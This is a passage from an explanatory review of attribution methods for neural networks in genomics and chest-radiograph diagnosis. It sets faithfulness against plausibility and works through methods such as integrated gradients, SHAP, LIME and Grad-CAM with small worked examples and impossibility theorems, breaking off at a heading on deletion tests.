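# Explaining neural network predictions in genomics and healthcare: faithfulness and clinical trust

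## What would make an explanation of a biomedical prediction faithful?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a computer tunes on examples until the function's outputs match known answers. Researchers in biology and medicine train such networks to predict how DNA controls genes, what a scan shows and how a patient will fare. A trained network may have millions of weights, and nobody could work out from reading them why a particular scan got a high score. Explanation methods try to provide that reason. Most produce a post-hoc explanation, which is an account of a prediction made after training that leaves the network unchanged, such as a scan with some areas coloured in or a line of DNA letters drawn taller where they counted for more.

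An explanation of a biomedical prediction may misreport what the network computed. It may also report the computation correctly but mislead readers about the disease, because the network relied on something unrelated to the disease. Whether a doctor or biologist finds the explanation convincing is a separate matter.

### Two networks

Cells raise or lower the activity of genes partly through transcription factors, which are proteins that attach to DNA. Each factor tends to attach where the DNA contains a short pattern called its motif. The motif of GATA1, a factor active in blood cells, is about six bases long; AGATAA is a typical instance. A matching pattern does not guarantee binding. *Perspective on recent developments and challenges in regulatory and systems genomics* (Zeitlinger, Roy and colleagues, 2025) explains that factors cooperate with one another and bind in different places in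 different cell types. This is why there is interest in neural networks that predict binding from the wider sequence.

*EvoAug* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2023) specifies a typical prediction task. Its network takes 200 bases of DNA, encoded as a 200 by 4 grid. Each base has four channels, one each for A, C, G and T, with a 1 in the channel for the base that is present and a 0 in the other three. The network outputs a single score between 0 (unbound) and 1 (bound). The known answers come from ChIP-seq, an experiment that recovers from cells the DNA fragments to which a chosen protein has attached. Stretches where those fragments pile up count as bound. The unbound examples are DNA that was accessible in the same kind of cell but showed no pile-up. Because both groups consist of accessible DNA, training does little to make the network encode whatever makes DNA accessible, which limits what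 any later explanation could reveal.

The second network takes a chest radiograph and returns a score for pneumonia. Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017), in *CheXNet*, described an early version, with 121 layers of computation and an input image shrunk to 224 by 224 pixels. Training consists of comparing the score with the known answer, shifting every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeating this over many thousands of films. The error, or loss, for one film is

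L = −w₊ · y · log p − w₋ · (1 − y) · log(1 − p)

where p is the score and y is 1 if the film carries the label "pneumonia" and 0 if it does not. The factor w₊ is the share of films without pneumonia in the training set, and w₋ is the share with it. Since pneumonia films are scarce, w₊ is the larger, and missing one of them costs more than a false alarm on a film without the label. A confident wrong score costs most of all.

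The formula has no term for lungs, so the model can use any pattern of pixels that lowers L. The labels came from software that searched the text of radiologists' reports, so y records whether a report named pneumonia, which is close to but not the same as whether the patient had an infection.

Developers test a network on data held back from training, which catches a network that has merely memorised its examples. Lee and colleagues, for instance, held back 20 percent of their sequences. Zeitlinger and colleagues take good performance on withheld DNA as a sign that the learned rules apply across the genome. That is reasonable up to a point, but a rule can hold throughout a dataset because of how the data were collected. Different rules can also fit the same examples equally well. *AttributionLab* (2023), a paper on testing explanations, makes the general point that even perfect accuracy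 would not guarantee that a network had learned the intended features.

### Model, world and reader

Most of these explanations are attributions, which give every input element (a base, a pixel, a lab value) a score for how much it contributed to one prediction. The scores form a heat map when laid over a medical image. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of the mathematics, treats attribution as one narrow task within explanation, which also includes pointing to similar examples or stating a rule.

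The terms used to judge attributions draw heavily on research on networks that process text. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) separated two properties that were often conflated. Plausibility is "how convincing the interpretation is to humans", and faithfulness is "how accurately it reflects the true reasoning process of the model". Their example is a system with an extra component, trained on explanations written by people, that generates a sentence to justify each of the model's decisions. These sentences tend to sound right because training rewarded that, but nothing ensures that they describe how the model reached its decisions.

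"Reasoning process" is a loose name for a long chain of arithmetic. For attributions, it means which inputs the score depended on and how much. Faithfulness also has other names. Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2025) call it fidelity in *Evaluating Explainability*, a framework from scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration, and Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019) call it descriptive accuracy in *Interpretable machine learning*.

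An explanation can be both faithful and plausible and still be wrong about the disease or the cell. Murdoch and colleagues identify two sources of error: the network may approximate the relationships in the data badly, and the explanation may approximate the network badly. To learn biology from an explanation, someone needs both approximations to be good and the data to represent the biology accurately, which genomic data often doesn't quite do. McAnany, Weilert and colleagues (2026), in *Positional interpretation of cis-regulatory code and nucleosome organization with deep learning models*, point out that some bases earn high scores because they predict a bias in the experiment. For example, an enzyme that cuts or tags DNA may prefer certain sequences, and a network trained on the resulting data will reproduce that preference. A faithful attribution then highlights those bases, although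 their scores don't show how the cell regulates its genes.

The term "ground truth", meaning an independent record of what matters, is therefore ambiguous unless the writer specifies whether it records the network's computation, the rule that generated the data, or the biology. *Genomic Model Research Must Move Beyond Anecdotal Evaluation of Interpretability Methods* (Zhou, Huang and Li, 2026) calls for much the same distinction in DNA models, with faithfulness and biological validity assessed separately.

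Plausibility has the least settled meaning of these terms. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) defines it as agreement with the user's own understanding of how the model works, so it depends on the user's knowledge and biases. Lago and colleagues measure it as overlap between a heat map and a reference answer, usually the region that experts have marked. However, their demonstration uses synthetic mammograms, where the exact position of every lesion is known from the simulation. Overlap with that position measures whether the heat map is correct about the disease, regardless of whether anyone finds it convincing.

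### The hospital marker

A hypothetical case shows how much these properties can diverge. Suppose that a pneumonia network is trained on radiographs from two hospitals. One treats many patients with pneumonia and the other few, and each places its own lead marker in the corner of every radiograph. The marker then predicts the label, so the network can lower its loss by detecting it. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) found that networks could tell which hospital a radiograph came from. Held-out radiographs from the same two hospitals carry the same markers, so the usual test would not reveal any reliance on them.

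Suppose a patient from the busier hospital has pneumonia, and the network gives their chest X-ray a score of 0.93. Covering the marker lowers the score to 0.10, but covering both lungs leaves it at 0.93, so the marker alone produced the correct prediction.

A heat map that highlights the lead marker is faithful to this network, but it is clinically wrong because the infection is not in the marker, and a radiologist would find it absurd. A heat map that highlights the cloudy patch in the patient's right lung is plausible and locates the disease, but it is unfaithful because the patch did not affect the score.

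To cover the remaining combinations, suppose the film also shows a faint second patch of pneumonia behind the heart, where most readers would overlook it, and an old scar in the left lung that looks like pneumonia but isn't. A map might highlight any of the four regions, whether or not the network depended on it.

| Region the map highlights | Is the disease there? | Does it convince a radiologist? | If the score did depend on it (faithful) | If the score depended on something else (unfaithful) |
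|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudy patch, right lung | Yes | Yes | A sound prediction with a sound account of it | A faulty network looks sound |
| Faint patch behind the heart | Yes | No | The radiologist may dismiss a finding she missed | The map hits the disease by luck |
| Old scar, left lung | No | Yes | Network and radiologist make the same mistake | The map is wrong about network and patient, and she believes it |
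| Hospital marker | No | No | The fault comes to light | A network that did use the lungs looks faulty |

A radiologist with the patient's full records could fill in the second and third columns. She could not tell from the map and the film which of the last two applies, because the picture is identical in both. Only experiments on the network can decide that. This is why Jacovi and Goldberg exclude human judgement from any evaluation of faithfulness. People who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also exclude human-made answer keys, such as a radiologist's outline of the infected area, because these record what the network should have used, and an explanation must be able to account for a wrong prediction.

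Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case, and the marker network supports this. A third hospital, with different markers, might consider buying the network. If a doctor there sees an explanation map that highlights the marker, she will reject the product. If the map highlights the cloudy patch instead, she has a reason to trust a network that will fail on her own patients.

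The framework of Lago and colleagues is slightly at odds with this. They also insist that plausibility and fidelity be measured separately, and they give a similar example of a flawed classifier that relies on patient information in the background of the image. But they would test explanation methods for plausibility before fidelity, and only methods that pass both would go on to trials with clinicians. In the case of the marker network, that sequence would reject a method for reporting the marker. Testing plausibility first is safer when developers already know from other evidence that the network uses the anatomy, but they can seldom assume this.

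Faithfulness also comes in degrees. A heat map loses information because it reduces millions of arithmetic steps to one number per pixel, and Jacovi and Goldberg argue that any such summary will misrepresent the computation for some inputs. They call perfect faithfulness a "unicorn" and prefer to ask how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a region of the input space. A method might be quite faithful for X-rays with one large opacity but much less faithful for those with several faint ones.

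### What each user needs

A developer debugging the pneumonia network needs little besides faithfulness. The map of the marker is the best result for her because it looks wrong. Lago and colleagues note that developers want to know the cause of a fault so they can fix it, for instance by collecting more balanced training data. An explanation that matched a radiologist's expectations more closely than the network's actual reasoning would hide that cause.

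Biologists need more from an explanation when they are looking for a mechanism. If an attribution highlights a run of bases next to the GATA1 motif, they want to conclude that those bases help GATA1 bind in the cell. That conclusion requires the attribution to be faithful to the network and the network to have learned the biology rather than experimental bias. Plausibility is a poor guide here. A familiar motif is reassuring, but a biologist looking for a new one has nothing to compare it with, and a rule that favoured familiar motifs would discard it. Zeitlinger and colleagues describe the usual solution, which is to test the prediction in the laboratory by editing the sequence with CRISPR or placing it next to a reporter gene whose activity is easy to measure.

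An explanation can be somewhat unfaithful to the model and still help researchers choose which experiment to run. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) contrasts this use with explaining a loan refusal. Someone refused a loan needs to know which inputs the bank's model used, since changing any others will not change the decision. A cancer biologist ranking genes for further testing is looking for possible causes and is not interested in one particular model. Suppose the expression levels of two genes rise and fall together across patients, but the model uses only the first gene. An attribution faithful to the model would give the second gene no credit, so the biologist might overlook it even though either gene could be the real cause. Sharing the credit between them misrepresents the model but keeps both genes on the list. The argument is sound for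 drawing up such a list, but shared credit is not evidence that the model used the second gene.

Clinicians must decide whether to rely on a particular score for a particular patient. *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task* (2022) gives plausibility a proper role in that decision. A doctor compares the explanation with what she knows and treats a mismatch as a warning of error. This check works only if the explanation map is reasonably faithful. Otherwise, the map may look odd because of a quirk in the explanation method, or may look sensible even though the score came from the marker.

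An explanation can improve clinicians' decisions without being faithful, so better decisions do not prove faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with a fictional system for text that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users soon make better decisions because they learn that highlighted punctuation indicates an error, although the highlights never reflect the model's computation.

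Explanations used to choose a treatment must meet a further requirement. Mattioli and Pelillo (2026), in *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences*, hold that physicians need causal detail to justify an intervention, and even a perfectly faithful attribution may not contain any. For example, a network might rate a patient at high risk of heart disease, and the attribution might single out cholesterol. If the attribution is faithful, the score depended on the cholesterol figure in the input. Whether lowering the patient's cholesterol would lower their risk is a question about the patient's body, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* warns that most attribution methods can answer it only under assumptions about the data that researchers rarely state.

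## How do attribution methods score the inputs?

Most attribution methods score the inputs by comparing the network's output for a scan or sequence with its output for an altered version. The user chooses the alteration, and the scores depend on it so heavily that two methods can give different scores for the same prediction without either being wrong.

A network small enough to work through by hand makes this easier to follow. Suppose it has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which record whether a stretch of DNA contains each of two motifs (1 for present, 0 for absent). The output is 1 for "bound" and 0 for "unbound". The network might have learned either of these rules:

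- Either suffices: f = min(1, x₁ + x₂)
- Both needed: f = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

The difference matters to a biologist because a mutation that destroys one motif leaves binding intact under "either suffices" but abolishes it under "both needed". The sequence to be explained contains both motifs, (1, 1), and the baseline contains neither, (0, 0), so both rules give 1 for the sequence and 0 for the baseline.

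### Deleting and covering

In silico mutagenesis swaps one DNA base at a time, runs the network again and records the change:

score(i, b) = f(x with base b at position i) − f(x)

Each position has three alternative bases, so a 200-base sequence needs 600 extra runs of the model. To plot one score per position, the analyst must average the three changes in the prediction or take the largest. If only one substitution destroys binding, the position scores much higher by the largest change than by the average.

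Occlusion does the same for images. The analyst covers a patch p and records how far the score falls:

score(p) = f(x) − f(x with patch p covered)

The previous section's test on the marker network was an occlusion, and it gives the hospital marker a score of 0.83 (0.93 − 0.10) and the lungs 0. These scores depend on the size of the patch and what fills it, but don't show either choice. A black patch on a radiograph resembles air, which can itself be a finding, and the score might also change only because no training film had a black square. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes filling the patch instead with content that is likely given the rest of the image, but this requires a second model to supply it.

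In the two-motif network, deleting one motif under "either suffices" doesn't change the output because the other is still there, so both motifs score 0. These scores are correct as a measure of whether the prediction would change if that motif alone were missing, but very misleading as a measure of whether the motif contributed. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, use nearly the same example and call the problem saturation. Under "both needed", deleting either motif takes the output from 1 to 0, so each motif scores 1. The scores add up to 2, although the output rose by only 1 from the baseline.

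### Gradient saliency

Gradient saliency is the slope of the output with respect to each input:

score(i) = ∂f/∂xᵢ

The gradient for an input measures how fast the output would change if that input changed by a tiny amount. A single backward pass through the network computes the gradients for all the inputs, using the same arithmetic as in training. Occlusion needs a separate run for every patch, so the gradient method takes far less computation for an image with thousands of pixels.

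At (1, 1), "either suffices" has levelled off at its maximum, so both slopes are 0, while "both needed" is still rising, with both slopes equal to 1. These gradients match the effects of single deletions, but gradients don't always do so. For example, the function (x₁x₂)³ gives the same output as "both needed" for all four possible inputs, yet its slopes at (1, 1) are 3, because the slope depends on how the function behaves between 0 and 1, where no real sequence lies. Genomics researchers often correct DNA gradients for a related reason before interpreting them.

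The method uses no baseline, but the analyst must choose which output to differentiate. Many classifiers compute a raw score z and convert it to a probability p between 0 and 1. The slope of p equals the slope of z multiplied by p(1 − p), a factor that is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99. Differentiating p instead of z therefore leaves the pattern within one scan unchanged, but gives a confident prediction a much fainter map than an uncertain one. Many maps also show only the size of the slope, not its sign, so they don't distinguish evidence for pneumonia from evidence against it.

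Two common variants alter the raw gradient. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many copies of the input with random noise added, and the analyst must choose how much noise to add. Gradient × input multiplies each gradient by the input's value, which for DNA keeps only the score of the base present at each position. *Predictive analyses of regulatory sequences with EUGENe* (Klie, Laub and colleagues, 2023), which presents a software toolkit, applies this second variant to networks that predict which proteins bind a piece of RNA.

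### Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, get round the flat stretch by averaging the slopes all the way from a baseline x′ to the input x. Their method, integrated gradients, gives input i the score

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ at x′ + α(x − x′) dα

where α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In practice the computer takes between 20 and 300 steps along the line.

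For the two motifs, the line runs through the points (α, α). Under "either suffices", the output rises until α reaches 0.5 and then stays at 1, so each motif's slope is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second. Under "both needed", each slope is 0 for the first half and 1 for the second. Each slope averages 0.5 along the line, so each motif scores 0.5 under both rules.

The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. Over a small step along the line, each input contributes its slope times the distance it moved, and these contributions add up to the change in output. Over all the steps, the changes in output add up to f(x) − f(x′), and each input's contributions add up to its score.

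Integrated gradients therefore divides the difference between the model's outputs for the input and the baseline, so the scores depend on the baseline. If the baseline already contains the first motif, (1, 0), then under "both needed" the second motif gets all the credit, (0, 1). Under "either suffices", the input and the baseline produce the same output, so the scores are (0, 0).

For images, a common baseline is a black picture. But the formula multiplies by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so a pixel that is black in the scan scores zero however much the network depends on it. This is a problem for a pneumothorax, which is air trapped outside the lung, because it appears dark on a radiograph. Analysts can instead use a blurred copy of the scan or average the scores over many training images, but each option changes what the scan is compared with. For DNA, Shrikumar and colleagues recommend either the background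 frequencies of the four bases or an average over several shuffled copies of the sequence. Shuffling keeps the proportions of the bases but breaks up most motifs. They suggest choosing a baseline by asking "what am I interested in measuring differences against?"

Shrikumar and colleagues designed their own method, DeepLIFT, to handle saturation in a single backward pass. The computer runs the network on the input and on the baseline, notes how much each internal unit changed, and passes credit backwards in proportion. For a unit that turns a number z into an activity y, their Rescale rule replaces the slope with the ratio

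m = Δy / Δz

where Δ is the difference between input and baseline. Multiplying these ratios from layer to layer, and adding over the routes through the network, gives each input a multiplier. The input's score is that multiplier times its own change.

To apply this to "either suffices", we can write the rule with one unit, h = max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂), and set f = 1 − h. Between (0, 0) and (1, 1), 1 − x₁ − x₂ falls from 1 to −1 and h falls from 1 to 0, so the ratio of the change in h to the change in its input is (−1) / (−2) = 0.5. Each motif enters h with weight −1 and h enters f with weight −1, so each motif scores (−1) × 0.5 × (−1) = 0.5. Each motif also scores 0.5 under "both needed".

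DeepLIFT also depends on something that the user rarely sees, which is how the network happens to be built. Take two small networks with non-negative inputs:

- A = max(0, x₁ − 1 − x₂)
- B = max(0, max(0, x₁ − 1) − x₂)

Networks A and B give the same output for every input. At (3, 1), with baseline (0, 0), DeepLIFT's Rescale rule gives (1.5, −0.5) for A and (2, −1) for B, while integrated gradients gives (1.5, −0.5) for both. Sundararajan and colleagues object to the difference in DeepLIFT's scores because training could produce either network by chance.

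Another problem with the Rescale rule is that when the output is the smaller of two inputs, it gives all the credit to one of them. DeepLIFT's second rule, RevealCancel, treats positive and negative changes separately. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) explains that RevealCancel averages the effect of the positive part before and after adding the negative part. Scores labelled "DeepLIFT" may come from either rule.

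### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. The players here are the inputs. They arrive one at a time in some order, and each gets credit for the change in output when it arrives. The Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders:

φᵢ = Σ over sets S without i of [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

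Here d is the number of inputs, |S| is the number already present, and v(S) is the output when only those inputs are present. The fraction is the chance that exactly the inputs in S are added before i.

Two motifs can be added in two orders. Under "either suffices", the first motif added raises the output from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing. Under "both needed", the first adds nothing and the second raises the output from 0 to 1. Each motif comes first in one order and second in the other, so each again averages 0.5 under both rules.

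An exact calculation needs the output for every subset of inputs, and 20 inputs have more than a million subsets. Defining v(S) is harder still, because most networks cannot run with an input missing. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which defines v(S) as the average output given the known values of the inputs in S. That average is difficult to estimate properly, so SHAP often treats the inputs as independent and fills in the missing ones with values from other patients.

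This shortcut can make the network score combinations of values that no real patient has. Haemoglobin and haematocrit, for example, both reflect the amount of red blood cells and nearly always rise and fall together, but the program may keep a very low haemoglobin and fill in an ordinary haematocrit.

Averaging only over realistic patients avoids this but can give credit to inputs that the network ignores. This can produce the shared credit in the previous section's example, where two genes are correlated and the network uses only the first. Suppose the two genes' levels always match, and this patient's level moves the output from an average of 0 to 1. Filling gaps independently gives the first gene a score of 1 and the second a score of 0. Averaging over realistic patients gives each gene 0.5, because knowing the second gene's level is enough to know the first's. The term "SHAP value" can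 refer to either version. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* reports that statisticians have argued for both and recommends that studies specify which one they used.

### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) introduced LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's behaviour around one input. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) sets out the procedure for images. Software divides the image into patches of similar pixels, called superpixels. It then makes many altered copies with random patches blanked out, runs the network on all of them, and fits a weighted linear model to the results. The model is

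g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φ_M z_M

where zⱼ is 1 if patch j is intact and 0 if it is blank, and φⱼ is the patch's attribution. The fit minimises

Σ π(z) × [f(image with patches z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g)

The weight π(z) is larger for copies that resemble the original, and Ω penalises complicated models. LIME shows which patches best account for the network's output in a neighbourhood of the image, and the analyst defines the neighbourhood.

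In the two-motif network, changing only the width of the neighbourhood changes LIME's scores. There are four possible sequences. If all four get equal weight, the fit gives each motif 0.5 under both the "either suffices" and "both needed" rules. If the intact sequence instead gets a weight of 1, each sequence missing one motif 0.5, and the sequence missing both 0.1, each motif scores 0.2 under "either suffices" and 0.8 under "both needed". As the last weight shrinks to zero, these scores approach 0 and 1, the same as for single deletions.

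Using LIME on images involves more choices. *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (2019), a study of biological images, stresses that the division into superpixels is crucial because LIME can only score whole patches. *Why Should I Trust You?* left open how many altered copies to use. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, used 1,000 copies and set the blanked patches to zero.

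Lundberg and Lee found weights that make LIME's regression return Shapley values exactly. With no penalty, they are

π(z) = (M − 1) / [ (M choose |z|) × |z| × (M − |z|) ]

where |z| is the number of patches left intact. The weight is infinite when all or none are intact, which forces the fit to match the network at both extremes. Their method, Kernel SHAP, estimates the fit from a sample of altered inputs. With ordinary LIME weights the fit may miss the very prediction it is meant to explain: the equal-weight fit above gives 1.25 for the intact sequence under "either suffices", where the network gives 1.

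### Disagreement without error

| Method | Either suffices | Both needed |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting one motif | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Gradient saliency | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| DeepLIFT (Rescale) | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Shapley values | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| LIME, equal weights | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| LIME, weights 1, 0.5 and 0.1 | 0.2, 0.2 | 0.8, 0.8 |

Every row is calculated correctly. Single deletions test whether each motif is necessary, while Shapley values divide the credit fairly among the motifs, so the numbers need not match. Methods also disagree on real networks. Zhou and colleagues found average rank correlations below 0.4 between methods run on the same DNA models. Some disagreement does reflect error, though. The methods tested in *AttributionLab* disagreed even on a network with hand-set weights, where the designers knew which pixels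 counted.

Agreement between methods can also mislead. Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and Shapley values all give each motif 0.5 under both rules, so their scores don't show which rule the network learned. The total change is 1 under both rules and the two motifs are interchangeable. Any method whose scores add up to the total change and are equal for interchangeable inputs must therefore give the same result.

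A biologist could find out which rule the network follows by running it on all four sequences, or by scoring the pair separately. For these inputs, "either suffices" equals x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂, and "both needed" equals x₁x₂. The pair gets −1 under the first rule, because the motifs duplicate each other, and +1 under the second, because they work only together. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes methods that compute such interaction scores for real networks. These methods take a lot of computation, since a 200-base sequence has 19,900 pairs of positions.

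### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM makes heat maps from a late layer of a convolutional network, a design that scans an image for local patterns. Its last convolutional layer holds a stack of coarse grids called feature maps, each recording where one learned pattern appears. In the chest radiograph network of Chapagai and colleagues, a 320 by 320 pixel film becomes 1,024 grids of 10 by 10 cells. Grad-CAM computes

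αₖ = average over the grid of ∂z/∂Aₖ(u, v)

map(u, v) = max(0, Σₖ αₖAₖ(u, v))

where Aₖ(u, v) is the strength of pattern k at cell (u, v) and z is the raw score for the disease. The software then stretches the small map over the film.

The map shows where the patterns in that layer raise the score. Its resolution depends on the choice of layer. In this network, each cell covers a square 32 pixels wide, but its value can depend on pixels well outside that square, so a bright cell does not show exactly which pixels raised the score. The "max(0, …)" step removes evidence against the disease.

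In many of these networks, the final step makes the map less informative than it seems. Global average pooling replaces each feature map with its average, and a linear layer combines the averages into the score:

z = b + Σₖ wₖ × (1/HW) Σᵤᵥ Aₖ(u, v)

Here wₖ is the weight on pattern k, b is a constant and HW is the number of cells. Swapping the order of the two sums gives

z = b + (1/HW) Σᵤᵥ M(u, v), where M(u, v) = Σₖ wₖAₖ(u, v)

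The average of the class activation map, M, equals z − b, the disease score minus a constant. The slope of z with respect to Aₖ(u, v) is wₖ/HW at every cell, so Grad-CAM produces M/HW with negative values set to zero. Chapagai and colleagues checked this on eight radiographs, and the two calculations differed by at most 0.000015 where the map's peak was 31.25.

The raw score is the average of the map plus a constant. For a map of four cells with values 6, 2, −1 and 1, and a constant of −1, the average is 2 and the raw score is 1, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.73. Because the score is calculated from the map, the map is not independent evidence that the score is right. A doctor might still treat the high score and the strong patch of colour as two reasons to believe the finding.

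The heatmap does add location. Rearranging the four values would move the bright spot without changing the score, and it may be useful to know whether the spot lies over a lung or a hospital marker. Experiments are needed to test whether location helps doctors catch wrong predictions, because the answer doesn't follow from the algebra.

### Attention weights

Transformers, the design behind language models and many newer DNA and image networks, compute their own weights as they run. At each position in a sequence, an attention layer mixes in information from other positions:

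output = Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ

The vector vⱼ holds the information from position j. The weights aⱼ are positive and sum to 1. They are convenient to display as attributions because the model already computes them when it makes a prediction.

An attention weight is position j's share in one mixing step. A position with a weight of 0.9 still contributes almost nothing if its vector is tiny, and later layers may discard its contribution. Deeper in the network, position j no longer represents a single word or DNA base, because earlier layers have mixed in its neighbours. A transformer also has many layers, usually with several sets of attention weights in each, so someone has to choose which weights to display or how to combine them.

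*Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes attention rollout, a way to combine attention weights from different layers. It averages each layer's table of weights with an identity matrix, to account for information that passes through the layer unchanged, and then multiplies the tables together. This tracks how the network mixes information across layers but still ignores the size of the vectors being mixed. The survey also cites work that changed attention weights substantially while leaving predictions nearly the same, which makes it hard to treat any one set of weights as the explanation. Other researchers defend attention as one possible explanation that needs testing. The weights also sum to 1 whatever the network predicts, so they cannot add up to the change in a disease score.

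### What the axioms guarantee

Researchers have tried to choose among attribution methods by stating axioms, or rules that any good method should obey. Sundararajan and colleagues start from two. Sensitivity requires that if changing one input from its baseline value changes the output, that input gets a non-zero score. Gradients violate this for f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x). Moving x from a baseline of 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1, but the slope at 2 is zero, so x gets a score of zero. Implementation invariance, which DeepLIFT violates, requires the same scores for any two networks that compute the same function.

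They add four more:

- Completeness: the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′).
- Dummy: an input that the function does not depend on scores zero.
- Linearity: if a network is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs.
- Symmetry: interchangeable inputs with equal values, and equal baseline values, get equal scores.

Integrated gradients satisfies all six. Other routes from baseline to input would give different scores, but Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only single route that always respects symmetry.

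SHAP has a similar theorem. Lundberg and Lee prove that Shapley values are the only additive scores that meet three requirements. Local accuracy is the same as completeness. Missingness gives an absent input a score of zero. Consistency means that an input's score does not fall if the network changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before, whichever other inputs are present. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) restates the theorem for a fixed rule on how to represent absent inputs, and a different rule gives different unique scores.

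Integrated gradients and Shapley values can both be unique because the proof for integrated gradients covers only methods that follow a single route. Shapley values average over many routes, each switching the inputs one by one from baseline to actual value, and Sundararajan and colleagues point out that such averages can satisfy their axioms too. Suppose the output is the smaller of two motif strengths, 1 and 3, with a baseline of (0, 0). Integrated gradients gives the weaker motif all the credit because that motif limits the output along the whole route, while Shapley values give each motif half. Sundararajan and colleagues write that "it seems somewhat subjective to prefer one result over the other."

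The axioms help rule out flawed scoring methods, such as those whose scores change when an engineer rearranges a network without changing its outputs. None of them guarantees that changing a high-scoring input would change the prediction, although doctors and biologists usually interpret a high score that way.

### An impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this reading can fail completely. They consider someone who uses a rule based only on attribution scores to infer how the network behaves when one input changes slightly. For example, the person might ask whether raising a lab value would raise the predicted risk, or whether the brightness of a marker pixel matters at all.

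The theorem applies under these conditions:

- The method is complete, and it is linear in a limited sense: if the network simply adds up separate functions of each input, each input's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP both qualify.
- The input can take a continuous range of values, and the baseline gives some weight to values outside the neighbourhood of interest.
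- The family of possible networks is rich enough to include functions with the local behaviour in question that bend elsewhere in straight-line pieces. Networks of moderate size meet this condition.

Then, for every rule the user might pick,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

when both are measured on the worst case in the family. Sensitivity is the chance of detecting the behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the chance of correctly ruling it out. Flipping a coin gives 0.5 for both, so no rule can guarantee more than guessing.

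An example with a single lab value shows why. The patient's value is 5 and the baseline is 0. Network A gives a risk of 0.2 at 0, 0.4 at 4, 0.5 at 5 and 0.6 at 6. Network B gives 0.2 at 0, 0.6 at 4, 0.5 at 5 and 0.4 at 6. Both are linear between these points. Near 5, raising the value raises the risk in A and lowers it in B, but completeness requires the same score for both, 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Changing B's output at 0 to 0.5 would make its score zero, although B would still respond just as strongly to the lab value near 5. The general proof uses the same method. It fixes the function's behaviour near the input, then changes the function far away to obtain any score.

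Bilodeau and colleagues mention a study of eligibility criteria for cancer trials that concluded a criterion had no effect on patients' survival if its Shapley value was near zero. Their theorem shows that the Shapley value alone does not justify that conclusion.

A worst case may be rare among networks trained on real data, so they also looked at typical behaviour. For a simple family of curves with random coefficients, they prove that a complete and linear score disagrees in sign with the slope between a quarter and half of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, moved individual inputs by up to 10 percent of their range, and compared the actual changes with the attributions. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than chance in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every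 method performed close to chance.

The image result is limited evidence about medical heat maps because the experiment tested single pixels in small pictures of digits, clothes and everyday objects, while a radiologist looks at whole regions. The theorem does not directly cover the two motifs, because each is only present or absent. Bilodeau and colleagues expect the proof to extend to inputs with more than a few distinct values, which would include most lab results but might not include the four DNA bases.

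Correlated inputs cause a separate difficulty. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of correlated inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once. For example, if one network relies more on the first of two correlated lab values and an equally accurate network relies more on the second, no single ranking of the two values can be correct for both networks. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that standard attributions can fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated inputs, and proposes scoring groups of inputs instead.

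Useful explanations are still possible. If the network is linear, the common methods recover its behaviour correctly. The gradient reliably shows whether a network responds to a small enough change in one input, even though it fails the sensitivity axiom. Anyone with access to the network can also change the input and rerun the network.

Bilodeau and colleagues give a guarantee for this last approach. Suppose the network's output can never change faster than the input, and we want to detect a response of more than 1 percent when one pixel changes by up to 5 percent. By their formula, testing five random values of the pixel detects such a response at least 92 percent of the time, with no false alarms. If ten pixels may vary together, detecting a response over 90 percent of the time takes roughly 20,000 runs.

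## How can faithfulness be tested?

Researchers rarely know what a network used to make a prediction, so they test attributions indirectly. They alter the input or the network and check whether the attribution scores fit the result, or they build a network whose workings they already know.

### Deletion and insertion

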